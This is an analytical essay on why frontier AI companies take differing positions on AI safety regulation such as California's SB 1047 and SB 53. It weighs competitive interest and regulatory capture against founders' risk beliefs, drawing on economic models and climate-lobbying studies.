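# Why AI firms support or oppose regulation: belief, mission and ideology against competitive interest

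## What AI firms have said about regulation, and the explanations on offer

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time. Five American firms are prominent in the debate over regulation: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees; Google, through its DeepMind division; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Since 2023, American legislators have proposed several laws that would impose safety duties on such firms. The firms have responded with letters, testimony, lobbying, draft laws of their own and money for election campaigns. A firm's regulatory stance is the position it takes on a given rule through any of these means.

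AI firms disagree about regulation, and it is not obvious why, since they train similar models on similar hardware and compete for many of the same customers and staff. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited that statement a year later in its analysis of SB 1047, a state bill about catastrophic risk. But in letters about the bill dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI put the word "OPPOSE" in its heading, while Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

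### What the measures require

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The Assembly committee estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model at the time. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an entry in the Californian news site's legislation tracker, gives the final terms. The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training began, be able to shut the model down fully, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. It prohibited them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning disasters on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

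Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires much less, so a firm that fought both bills was fighting quite different requirements. The law's main duties fall on developers that pass the same computing threshold and also earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no standard for the framework's quality. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed about a dozen changes to the bill meant to address opponents' concerns, including removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

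New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) likewise requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is another state law on frontier AI.

Congress could preempt all of these state laws, meaning that a federal law would override them. A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, while a ceiling would not, and the firms' dispute is mostly about ceilings. How a ceiling would affect them depends on what comes with it. A proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which failed in 2025, would not have replaced state safety duties with federal ones. Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that it would displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but would also require third-party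 evaluators to assess companies' models for catastrophic risk. A firm could support one of these proposals and oppose the other without contradicting itself.

The table gives the positions. A dash means that the firm's own position is not established.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (California, 2024): safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | "Support if Amended" (23 July 2024); benefits "likely outweigh its costs", no endorsement (21 August 2024) | Opposed (21 August 2024) | Opposed unless amended | Opposed, citing "significant concerns" | Musk in favour |
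| **SB 53** (California, 2025): published safety framework, incident reports | In favour (September 2025) | Opposed; wanted a national policy | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed; Meta welcomed the bill, with reservations, after it passed | — |
| **RAISE Act** (New York, 2025): published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Policy chief critical in 2025 | — | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | — |
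| **SB 315** (Illinois): state rules for frontier AI | — | — | — | — | — |
| **Federal preemption**: federal law overrides state AI laws | Against in 2025; its own 2026 draft bill would override state frontier-AI laws | In favour, including the ten-year ban on state rules | In favour, with light federal rules | In favour | Opposes state rules and has fought several in court |

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. In July 2026 Anthropic said it had supported new transparency laws "in several states" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*). Those states probably include New York and perhaps Illinois, though the company did not name them in that remark.

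The entries for trade groups need more careful interpretation. No frontier developer appears on either side of the official list of supporters and opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024, or of the SB 53 list that the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) verified on 9 September 2025. The opponents are bodies such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Google and Meta among its members. Coding stances from the SB 53 list alone would mark every developer as silent. Yet Anthropic endorsed the bill that same week, the first large AI company to do so according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that OpenAI opposed it. A firm that stays off the list may be indifferent, or it may be letting an association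 oppose the bill for it. An association's position is only weak evidence about any one member, since members can disagree.

Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 conflict. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) took the August letter as support, and CalMatters (2024) listed the company among the bill's backers. The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, counted it with OpenAI among the firms "pushing against the bill". Anthropic's letters resolve most of this conflict. On 23 July 2024, under the heading "Support if Amended", Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised support if legislators accepted all its amendments, but did not commit itself either way if they accepted only some. They accepted many but not all. On 21 August, Anthropic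 (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this" and did not ask him to sign. It had moved from conditional opposition to a position slightly more favorable than neutrality. Both "support if amended" and Google's "oppose unless amended" withhold support from the current text and make a change of position depend on changes to the bill, though Google's label sounds much more hostile.

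OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions, but their stated reasons differed less over which level of government should act than over how long it was safe to wait. OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness, which belong with the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. In its August letter, Anthropic conceded that such risks might in theory be best handled federally, but argued that Congress would probably not act in time, because models could be open to serious misuse in as little as one to three years. It defended SB 53 on the same ground a year later.

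The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, had written to Wiener objecting to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta was then publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A duty that continues after a model's release burdens a firm that gives its models away more than one that keeps them on its own servers. The difference in positions is therefore hardest to explain between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses looked most alike.

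A firm's stated reasons are only a starting point for explaining its position, since a firm that dislikes a bill for selfish reasons will look for a respectable one to give. Firms also leave things out of their letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) observed that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters against SB 1047 but said little about its whistleblower protections.

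None of these firms is simply for or against regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in July 2026 for governments to set the rules for AI. A month earlier, Fast Company Middle East reports, he had told a Senate committee that developers should not need government approval to release a model. He could sincerely hold both positions, because they concern different rules.

### Five explanations

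Commentators explain these stances in five main ways, and often in some mixture of them.

Competitive interest is the effect a rule would have on a firm's profits, relative to its rivals and to having no rule. A rule that costs a firm money can still benefit it if the rule burdens competitors more and their customers switch to the firm. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Regulatory capture is the usual name for an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit. On this account, a firm supports rules that leave it better off, opposes the others, and changes its stance when its position in the market changes.

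Risk belief is a person's estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophic harm, and how soon. If risk belief drives firms' positions on regulation, a firm whose leaders think catastrophe is more likely and closer will support stricter rules to prevent it, including rules that hurt its own business.

Ideology here means a general view of what governments and markets should do, in AI and in other industries. If ideology explains why executives and investors distrust AI regulation, we would expect them to also distrust regulation of industries such as finance or energy, even where they have no money at stake.

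A mission is a purpose other than profit that a firm has adopted. OpenAI began its letter against SB 1047 by saying that it was founded to create safe artificial general intelligence "for the benefit of all of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Some missions are backed by a control structure, such as a board that answers to someone other than shareholders, while others have nothing to enforce them. If missions influence what firms say about regulation, a firm with a mission will take positions that an ordinary profit-seeking firm with the same place in the market would not. It should also hold to those positions more firmly if its structure gives someone the power to enforce the mission.

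The last explanation is that firms take public stances to improve their reputation and attract staff. Customers, officials and researchers may prefer to deal with a firm that looks responsible, and a public stance can help it look that way. The stance is most persuasive when it is a costly signal, an action that a firm without the claimed quality would find too expensive to copy. If this explanation is right, a firm's public stance will follow the views of the people it most wants to impress, and the firm will care less about what it says where those people cannot hear.

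Reputation and competitive interest are easy to confuse as motives for supporting regulation, because both lead to profit. But a firm that endorses a bill to look responsible gains from the endorsement itself and can do very well even if the bill dies in committee, whereas a firm that wants to burden its rivals needs the bill to pass.

The other boundaries are less clear. People tend to believe what benefits or pleases them, without any conscious deceit, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. An executive may sincerely hold a view about AI risk partly because the company's fortunes depend on it. Since the view is then both her belief and in her interest, it is more useful to ask whether she would still hold it if her interest changed.

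### Why the same stance can have different causes

Suppose a legislature proposes requiring a licence to train a frontier model. One market leader endorses the bill because its founders fear a catastrophe and want every developer supervised. Another endorses it because getting a licence takes lawyers, auditors and months of paperwork, which it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. Both firms send the legislature the same letter of support. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from the behaviour which one explains a firm's support.

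A little probability makes the point exact. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave it:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | fears catastrophe) ÷ P(evidence | fears competitors)

If a firm that fears catastrophe and a firm that fears competitors would each endorse the licence with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so an observer who started at even odds is still at even odds after reading the letter. Now suppose that legislators amend the bill to bind the market leader and exempt its rivals, and that the firm still supports it. If a firm that fears catastrophe would do this with probability 0.6 and one that fears competitors with probability 0.2, the ratio is 3, and the odds become three to one that the firm fears catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but in real cases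 too, the useful evidence is conduct that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other.

SB 1047 could be read as either hurting or helping large AI firms. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill would fall on large frontier labs like itself, "while largely exempting smaller players". If so, supporting it would have been a poor way for a large firm to hold back start-ups. But the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had opposed an earlier version, arguing that it would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by treating existing models, and models built on them, more leniently than new ones. Competitive interest could therefore be made to explain any firm's stance by choosing whichever description fitted. The explanation can be tested only by working out whom a rule would help before looking at who supports it.

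The difficulty also applies to firms that oppose regulation. One company may oppose a bill because it would be expensive, and another because its managers think it would not make anyone safer. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 could reflect either motive.

### What a firm asks for and what it wants

Even a complete record of motives would leave a further problem, because the positions firms take depend partly on what they expect to happen. Political scientists distinguish an actor's sincere preference, which is what it would choose if the decision were its own, from its strategic preference, which is what it asks for given its expectations. The distinction comes from a dispute about the American welfare state. Some scholars had cited businessmen's support for the Social Security Act of 1935 as evidence that employers wanted such a law. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, in *Business Power and Social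 Policy* (2002), objected that the Depression had by then badly weakened business influence in Washington. Employers who expected some law to pass had reason to support the version they disliked least, so their support shows little about what they would have chosen when they had more influence. David Broockman examined the same difficulty in business support for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, and called it the "problem of preferences" in the title of a 2012 article.

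A hypothetical firm values having no rule at 10, a weak rule at 6 and a strict rule at 1, and its support will decide whether a weak bill passes. If the bill fails, a strict one follows with probability *p*; otherwise there is no rule. The expected value to the firm of blocking the weak bill is 10(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 10 − 9*p*. This is less than 6 when *p* is above 4/9, so the firm should then endorse the bill. The firm can therefore switch from opposing the bill to supporting it because it thinks a strict rule has become more likely, even if its opinion of regulation is unchanged.

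A second firm has the opposite preferences, valuing the strict rule at 10, the weak one at 6 and no rule at 1. Blocking the weak bill is worth 1 + 9*p* to this firm, so it should oppose the bill once *p* passes 5/9. If *p* is 0.6, the firm that dislikes regulation endorses the weak bill and the firm that wants strict regulation fights it. An observer who took these positions at face value would conclude the opposite of what each firm wants.

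When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, the state Senate had already passed an earlier version 37–0, and a sponsor told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. A company that would have preferred no law could have expected this one to pass and endorsed it to gain goodwill. But Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, it was still uncertain whether he would sign this one, and none of Anthropic's large competitors had endorsed it.

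OpenAI's preference for federal rules is open to the same doubt. Its letter on SB 1047 names three bills in Congress that it supported. As OpenAI describes them, one gave legislative backing to a government AI safety institute, another widened access to computing for research, and the third addressed AI education. None put a safety duty on OpenAI. A company that wanted binding federal rules might have supported these bills because they were what was available in the meantime, but so might a company that preferred Congress to the states because Congress was unlikely to act. To decide between these explanations, one would need to know what OpenAI expected Congress to do and how it behaves when a binding federal bill has a real chance of passing.

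## The case for competitive interest

The case that competitive interest drives AI firms' stances on regulation rests partly on older research and partly on which firms could most easily comply with the proposed rules. Economists explained why a company might want regulation long before frontier AI models existed, and political scientists have since tested the idea on other industries.

### Why a company might want regulation

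The modern argument begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Only a government can forbid somebody else to trade, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers over cash in most cases. Oil import quotas, he wrote, cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share the cash with everyone who opened a new refinery.

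Stigler used trucks as his example of a restricted substitute. In the early 1930s they were taking business from the railroads, which helped write the state rules on truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler's theory is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase. He also described a limit on what the largest companies can obtain, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market and regulation tends to treat them generously. Under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

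A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists several weaknesses in Stigler's theory. His phrase "as a rule" is too strong, since some regulation plainly hurts business, and the theory does not easily explain why the United States later repealed many of the entry and price controls that had protected airlines and truckers. He also wrote of "the industry" as though its members agreed, which is a serious defect for anyone studying why AI firms disagree.

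*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can hurt competitors in its own industry. It can cut prices below cost until they leave, losing money now in the hope of recovering it later. Or it can raise their costs, which pays immediately and works even if they stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

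In their model, a rule that raises everybody's costs still benefits the dominant firm if

rise in the market price > rise in the dominant firm's own average cost

with its output held constant. The price rises because the smaller firms, facing higher costs, produce less. How far it rises depends on the customers. If they can easily switch to something outside the rule's reach, the price hardly moves, and the dominant firm has taken on a cost for nothing. Foreign AI models that escaped an American rule would weaken the strategy in just this way.

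Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. In 1976 he joined a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but he found that people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) compared them to bootleggers, who benefited from Sunday closing laws because they could sell liquor while the bars were shut. Baptists campaigned for the same laws on moral grounds. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the law addressed a real public concern.

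In the AI version, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers are firms that would gain customers from a safety law. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists can be sincere and correct. Drink did real harm whether or not bootleggers profited from the closing laws, and an AI firm's profit from a safety rule is likewise no evidence that the risk is imaginary. The AI case is harder to judge because Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were separate people, while an AI firm can have both founders who fear a catastrophe and a market position that a safety law would improve.

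### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A large AI firm has annual revenue of $10 billion and profit of $2 billion. A small one has revenue of $200 million and profit of $20 million. A new law requires each to spend $50 million a year on testing, auditors and lawyers. That is 0.5% of the large firm's revenue and 25% of the small firm's.

The small firm's $20 million profit becomes a $30 million loss, and the firm closes. Suppose half its customers, who spend $100 million a year, move to the large firm. The large firm has already built its model, and each extra dollar of sales costs it only 40 cents to serve. It gains $60 million from the new customers and pays $50 million to comply, so it ends up $10 million better off than without the law.

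| | No law | Law covers both firms | Law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large firm's yearly profit** | $2,000 million | $2,010 million | $1,950 million |
| **Small firm's yearly profit** | $20 million | Closes | $20 million |

The law helps the large firm only if compliance costs between $20 million and $60 million. Below that range, the small firm pays and stays in the market, so the large firm gains only an expense. Above it, compliance costs the large firm more than the new customers are worth. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, also work out a range of costs within which the strategy is profitable. They note that most earlier theory dealt with costs that rise with output, whereas the cost of an audit or a legal team is largely fixed.

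The strategy is much more attractive when there are more rivals. If the law closed ten firms like the small one, the large firm would gain $600 million for the same $50 million. But a start-up might not close at all if its investors are willing to finance years of losses.

Now suppose the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, as SB 53 does for its main duties. The small firm pays nothing and keeps its customers, while the large firm is $50 million worse off. A large firm that cared only about profit would therefore oppose this law but support it without the exemption.

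The market leader could still keep some advantage, because some firms might stay small to avoid compliance costs. A growing firm with a 10% profit margin earns $50 million just below the threshold. Once it crosses, compliance costs use up all of that profit, and it needs $1 billion in revenue to earn $50 million again.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover far more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. SB 53's revenue test protects such firms. SB 1047's $100 million cost test was a partial safeguard, because computing gets cheaper and more models would fall below that cost.

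### The charge against the leading labs

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls the strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, and so shuts out start-ups and open-source models. Fortune also reports the investor Gavin Baker's claim that people he trusts had heard Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's claim is hearsay, and expecting to win a market is different from planning to win it through regulation.

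The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that no generic medicine could ever pass it. Its argument is explicitly about the effect of the rules, "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". That makes it easier to defend but less useful for explaining Anthropic's stance, since a rule can benefit a firm that supported it for other reasons.

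Public-choice scholars, who study politics with the assumptions of economics, make a more general case. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for one technology tend to "entrench incumbents". A few large companies each have a lot at stake in the details of such a law, while millions of users each have little, so the companies organise and the users do not. Dickinson would rather leave AI to general rules about fraud, injury and contract, which technology companies did not write. This argument explains why large firms would influence an AI law once legislators had decided to write one, but not why some of them would ask for one.

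By the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each proposed a form of AI oversight modelled on an existing regulator. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals and observed that the three companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

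All three men would apply their rules only to the most capable models. This answers part of the charge, because most start-ups do not train such models. But the newcomers facing review would be those close enough to the frontier to threaten the leaders.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Revenue and cost tests do not help a developer whose burden depends on how it releases its models. Duties that continue after release fall most heavily on open-weight developers, and Ball notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply. An open-weight developer might therefore be unable to comply with a monitoring rule, no matter how much it spent.

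The issue became urgent in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Stigler had remarked that butter producers want to suppress margarine, and Kimi K3 was similarly a cheap substitute for what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Sacks and other critics objected that the resulting scrutiny could make it harder for competitors to release models.

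The two companies' positions differed more than that headline implies. Amodei argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because developers cannot withdraw them. OpenAI complained mainly about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. American officials accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models. OpenAI did not explain how open-weight models would fit into that framework.

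The two companies then took different positions on an open letter dated 24 July, which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported 77 signatories at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, later counted 235. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, and that it was now alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depended on.

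Competitive interest explains the warnings about open-weight models better than it explains this split. All three companies sell access to closed models, and Kimi K3 threatened that business. OpenAI had some reason to sign because it had published an open-weight model of its own. A company can also oppose a ban while hoping for restrictions short of a ban on its competitors. But anyone who attributes Anthropic's refusal to its commercial interests should apply the same reasoning to the signatories. Nvidia, which led the campaign for the letter, sells chips to people who run open-weight models.

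Amodei answered three days after the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments. Such a ban would have protected Anthropic's sales, so his opposition is evidence against the capture account, but weak evidence because he was already under attack for supposedly wanting the ban. He also continued to argue for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments. That policy would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but someone who feared those governments' use of AI would support it too.

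### Evidence from climate legislation

The best tests of the theory come from the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a climate bill often called Waxman–Markey. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The US House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Many companies opposed the bill, while some lobbied for it even though it would have raised their costs.

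*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) begins with two aluminium producers. Alcoa campaigned for a bill that would have put a price on carbon, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity. Alcoa had contracts that supplied nearly 70% of its smelting operations with hydroelectric power, while Noranda's only American smelter bought electricity from a utility that relied almost entirely on coal. The carbon price would therefore have hurt Noranda much more.

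Kennard's model gives an exact condition for when such a difference is large enough. Two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make. A rule raises the first firm's cost per unit by *c* and its competitor's by *d*. The first firm's output then changes by

(*d* − 2*c*) ÷ 3

and its profit moves in the same direction. Its own cost counts twice as much as its competitor's, so it gains only if the rule costs the competitor more than twice as much per unit. A slight advantage in compliance is not enough.

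Competitors that the law doesn't bind make the condition harder to meet. If the law binds *M* of the *N* firms in a market, a bound firm gains only when its bound competitors' costs rise, on average, by more than *N* ÷ (*M* − 1) times as much as its own. With five domestic firms, all bound, and no foreign ones, the threshold is 1.25. Adding three foreign firms that the law doesn't bind raises it to 2.

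To test the theory, Kennard collected data on 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries. A company counted as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated competitors' costs in two ways, using the share of other firms in the same industry located where electricity came largely from coal and the share located where there were coal reserves. A company one standard deviation above the average on either measure was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill, compared with the base rate. The company's own exposure to coal made no statistically significant difference.

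This fits the theory well, since competitors' costs predicted support and the company's own costs did not. But few companies lobbied for the bill, so a 70% increase is small in absolute terms. Missing data also reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. Kennard calls the estimates "purely correlational", and industries concentrated in coal regions may differ from others in ways the analysis missed. Some supporters may have been trying to soften a law they expected to pass.

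Xcel Energy's change of position supports the same explanation. The Colorado utility opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the requirement was much harder on competitors with older gas plants, and it joined the campaign for a stricter one in 2007.

Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, studied how power companies lobbied on this and other climate bills. Companies that used renewable energy or natural gas expected to gain, and were much more likely to lobby individually. Coal users, who expected to lose, worked mainly through trade associations. Their supporting information, published in 2014, covers 1,655 utilities, of which 4.9% lobbied on the House bill. More renewable or gas generation made lobbying more likely, while coal generation had no clear effect once the analysis included the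 other fuels. These figures show whether a utility lobbied, but not which side it took.

Something similar happened in California, where Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in its own name and most of the opposition came from trade associations. But OpenAI and Meta wrote their own letters against SB 1047, so an AI firm that expects to lose from a bill does not always leave it to a trade association to oppose it.

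Companies also spent more on lobbying when they had more to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey bill. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, published by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, describes the research, in which Ashwin Rode and a co-author used share prices to estimate these gains and losses. The expected winners spent more in total than the expected losers, but Rode reports that the losers' lobbying appeared to be more effective.

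### Predicting who gains

The climate researchers could test competitive interest because they measured costs separately from stances. Without separate measurements, the theory can be made to fit any stance, as Musk's support for SB 1047 shows. His company, xAI, started late, so it may have benefited from anything that slowed the leaders. But a late starter also has less experience with compliance, which would have seemed an equally good explanation if Musk had opposed the bill.

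Costs alone give a rough prediction of which large firms would gain or lose from SB 1047. The bill exempted small developers, so only the five large firms matter. Suppose that compliance would have cost four of them one unit each, and Meta more, because it published its models' weights. By Kennard's formula, each of the other four gains if Meta's cost is more than 2 units. If three foreign competitors are not subject to the law, the four gain only if Meta's cost is more than 5 units, and Meta loses with or without those competitors.

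This simple version correctly predicts that Meta would oppose the bill. Its prediction for the other four depends on how much worse off the bill would have left Meta, which can't be known without studying the bill's requirements in detail. Either way, the four would gain or lose together, so they should have taken the same side. Instead, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, Anthropic ended slightly in favour, and Musk supported it.

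A defender of the theory would reply that the four firms' costs were not equal. Anthropic might already have been doing more of what the bill required, so it would have had less to change, like Alcoa with its hydroelectric power. An outsider could check this by comparing each firm's practices with the bill. The result would still be hard to interpret, since a firm might have adopted expensive safety practices because its founders feared a catastrophe. Their beliefs would then have created the commercial advantage, and both explanations would predict support for the bill.

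In July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts, a few weeks after Anthropic had endorsed a stricter version, Axios reports. Only the stricter version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. If competitive interest explains the difference, the tests should have cost Anthropic considerably less than they cost its competitors, or brought it some other commercial benefit, such as a better reputation. Without evidence of either, competitive interest explains why a large company might accept the weaker version, but not why Anthropic preferred the stricter one.

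### Amodei's reply

In August 2026 Amodei responded publicly to Baker. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He said a "Silicon Valley shorthand" equates regulation with capture, and capture with concentrated power. He called this "an overly simplified picture of the world", since many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power, though he did not necessarily agree with them either.

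He is right that a company's support for regulation does not prove capture. As ProMarket observes, the consumer and environmental laws of the 1970s are difficult to explain as favours to the companies that had to obey them. But Sacks also objects to a particular kind of rule, and a general defence of regulation does not address that objection. An agency that could block a model's release would probably be easier for Anthropic to deal with than for a new challenger. How much easier would depend on the fees, the length of the review and whether open-weight developers could realistically pass it. Legislators could write those terms to favour challengers, as the government did for small refineries in 1959. Anthropic's response to such a proposal would be better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general.

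## The case for founders' beliefs about AI risk

A founder who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to want rules for the whole industry. One careful company cannot prevent a disaster that a careless competitor might cause, and it may lose customers to that competitor by being careful. On this explanation, Anthropic asks for binding rules because its leaders think the danger is real, and Meta resists them because its leaders doubt it.

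### Why restraint by one firm is not enough

Economists call this a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by not holding back. An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead a founder to support regulation.

Two firms compete to release AI models. If both rush, each makes a profit of 5. If both take time over safety, each makes 4. If only one is careful, it makes 1 and its competitor makes 8. Each firm that rushes also adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, which the first firm's founder counts as a loss of 40. Each rushing firm therefore costs him 0.05 × 40, or 2, whether or not it is his own. Subtracting these expected losses from his profit gives his payoffs:

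| | Competitor is careful | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **He is careful** | 4 | −1 |
| **He rushes** | 6 | 1 |

A founder who believes AI is risky does better by rushing, whatever his competitor does. If the competitor's founder has the same beliefs, both rush and each gets a payoff of 1. A law that forced both to be careful would give each of them 4, so both should support it but keep rushing until it passes. A founder who saw no risk would compare only the profits, and he would oppose the law because it would cut his from 5 to 4.

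The example also shows how much risk a founder has to see. Let *q* be the probability that each rushing firm adds and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. Being careful alone costs the founder 4 in profit and saves him *qL*. The law costs him only 1 and saves 2*qL*, because it restrains both firms. He should therefore support the law if

*qL* > 0.5

but be careful without a law only if

*qL* > 4

With *L* at 40, these thresholds are 1.25 and 10 percentage points per firm. A founder whose estimate lies between them will race his competitors while asking the government to stop the race, without contradicting himself. This behavior doesn't prove he is sincere, because a founder who saw no danger could do both if he liked the publicity and expected the law to fail.

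Whether a founder should support the law depends largely on how well it would work. At the original 5 percentage points per firm, the founder should support it only if it removes more than a quarter of the risk. Two founders with the same fears can therefore disagree about a bill because they disagree about how well its design would work.

The law in the example costs both firms the same, so in Kennard's model a company that cared only about profit would not gain from it. Such a company gains only if a rule costs its competitor more than twice as much. A founder who fears a catastrophe could accept the law anyway, or even one that cost his firm more than its competitor. The motives are harder to tell apart when an American firm wants foreign competitors restrained. Competitors not bound by the law would keep adding risk and taking customers, so fear and profit are both reasons to restrain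 them.

### What the founders say they believe

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the collective-action argument. He says that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and that commercial competition will make it harder for any company to focus on safety. He concludes that "the only solution is legislation".

His view of the risk is more moderate than that conclusion might suggest. He denies that AI systems are bound to turn against people, or even that theory makes this probable, but he calls it a real risk. In a 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, he put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10% to 25%, from human misuse as well as loss of control. He also thinks there may be little time, and in his January essay he allows that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive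 within one or two years.

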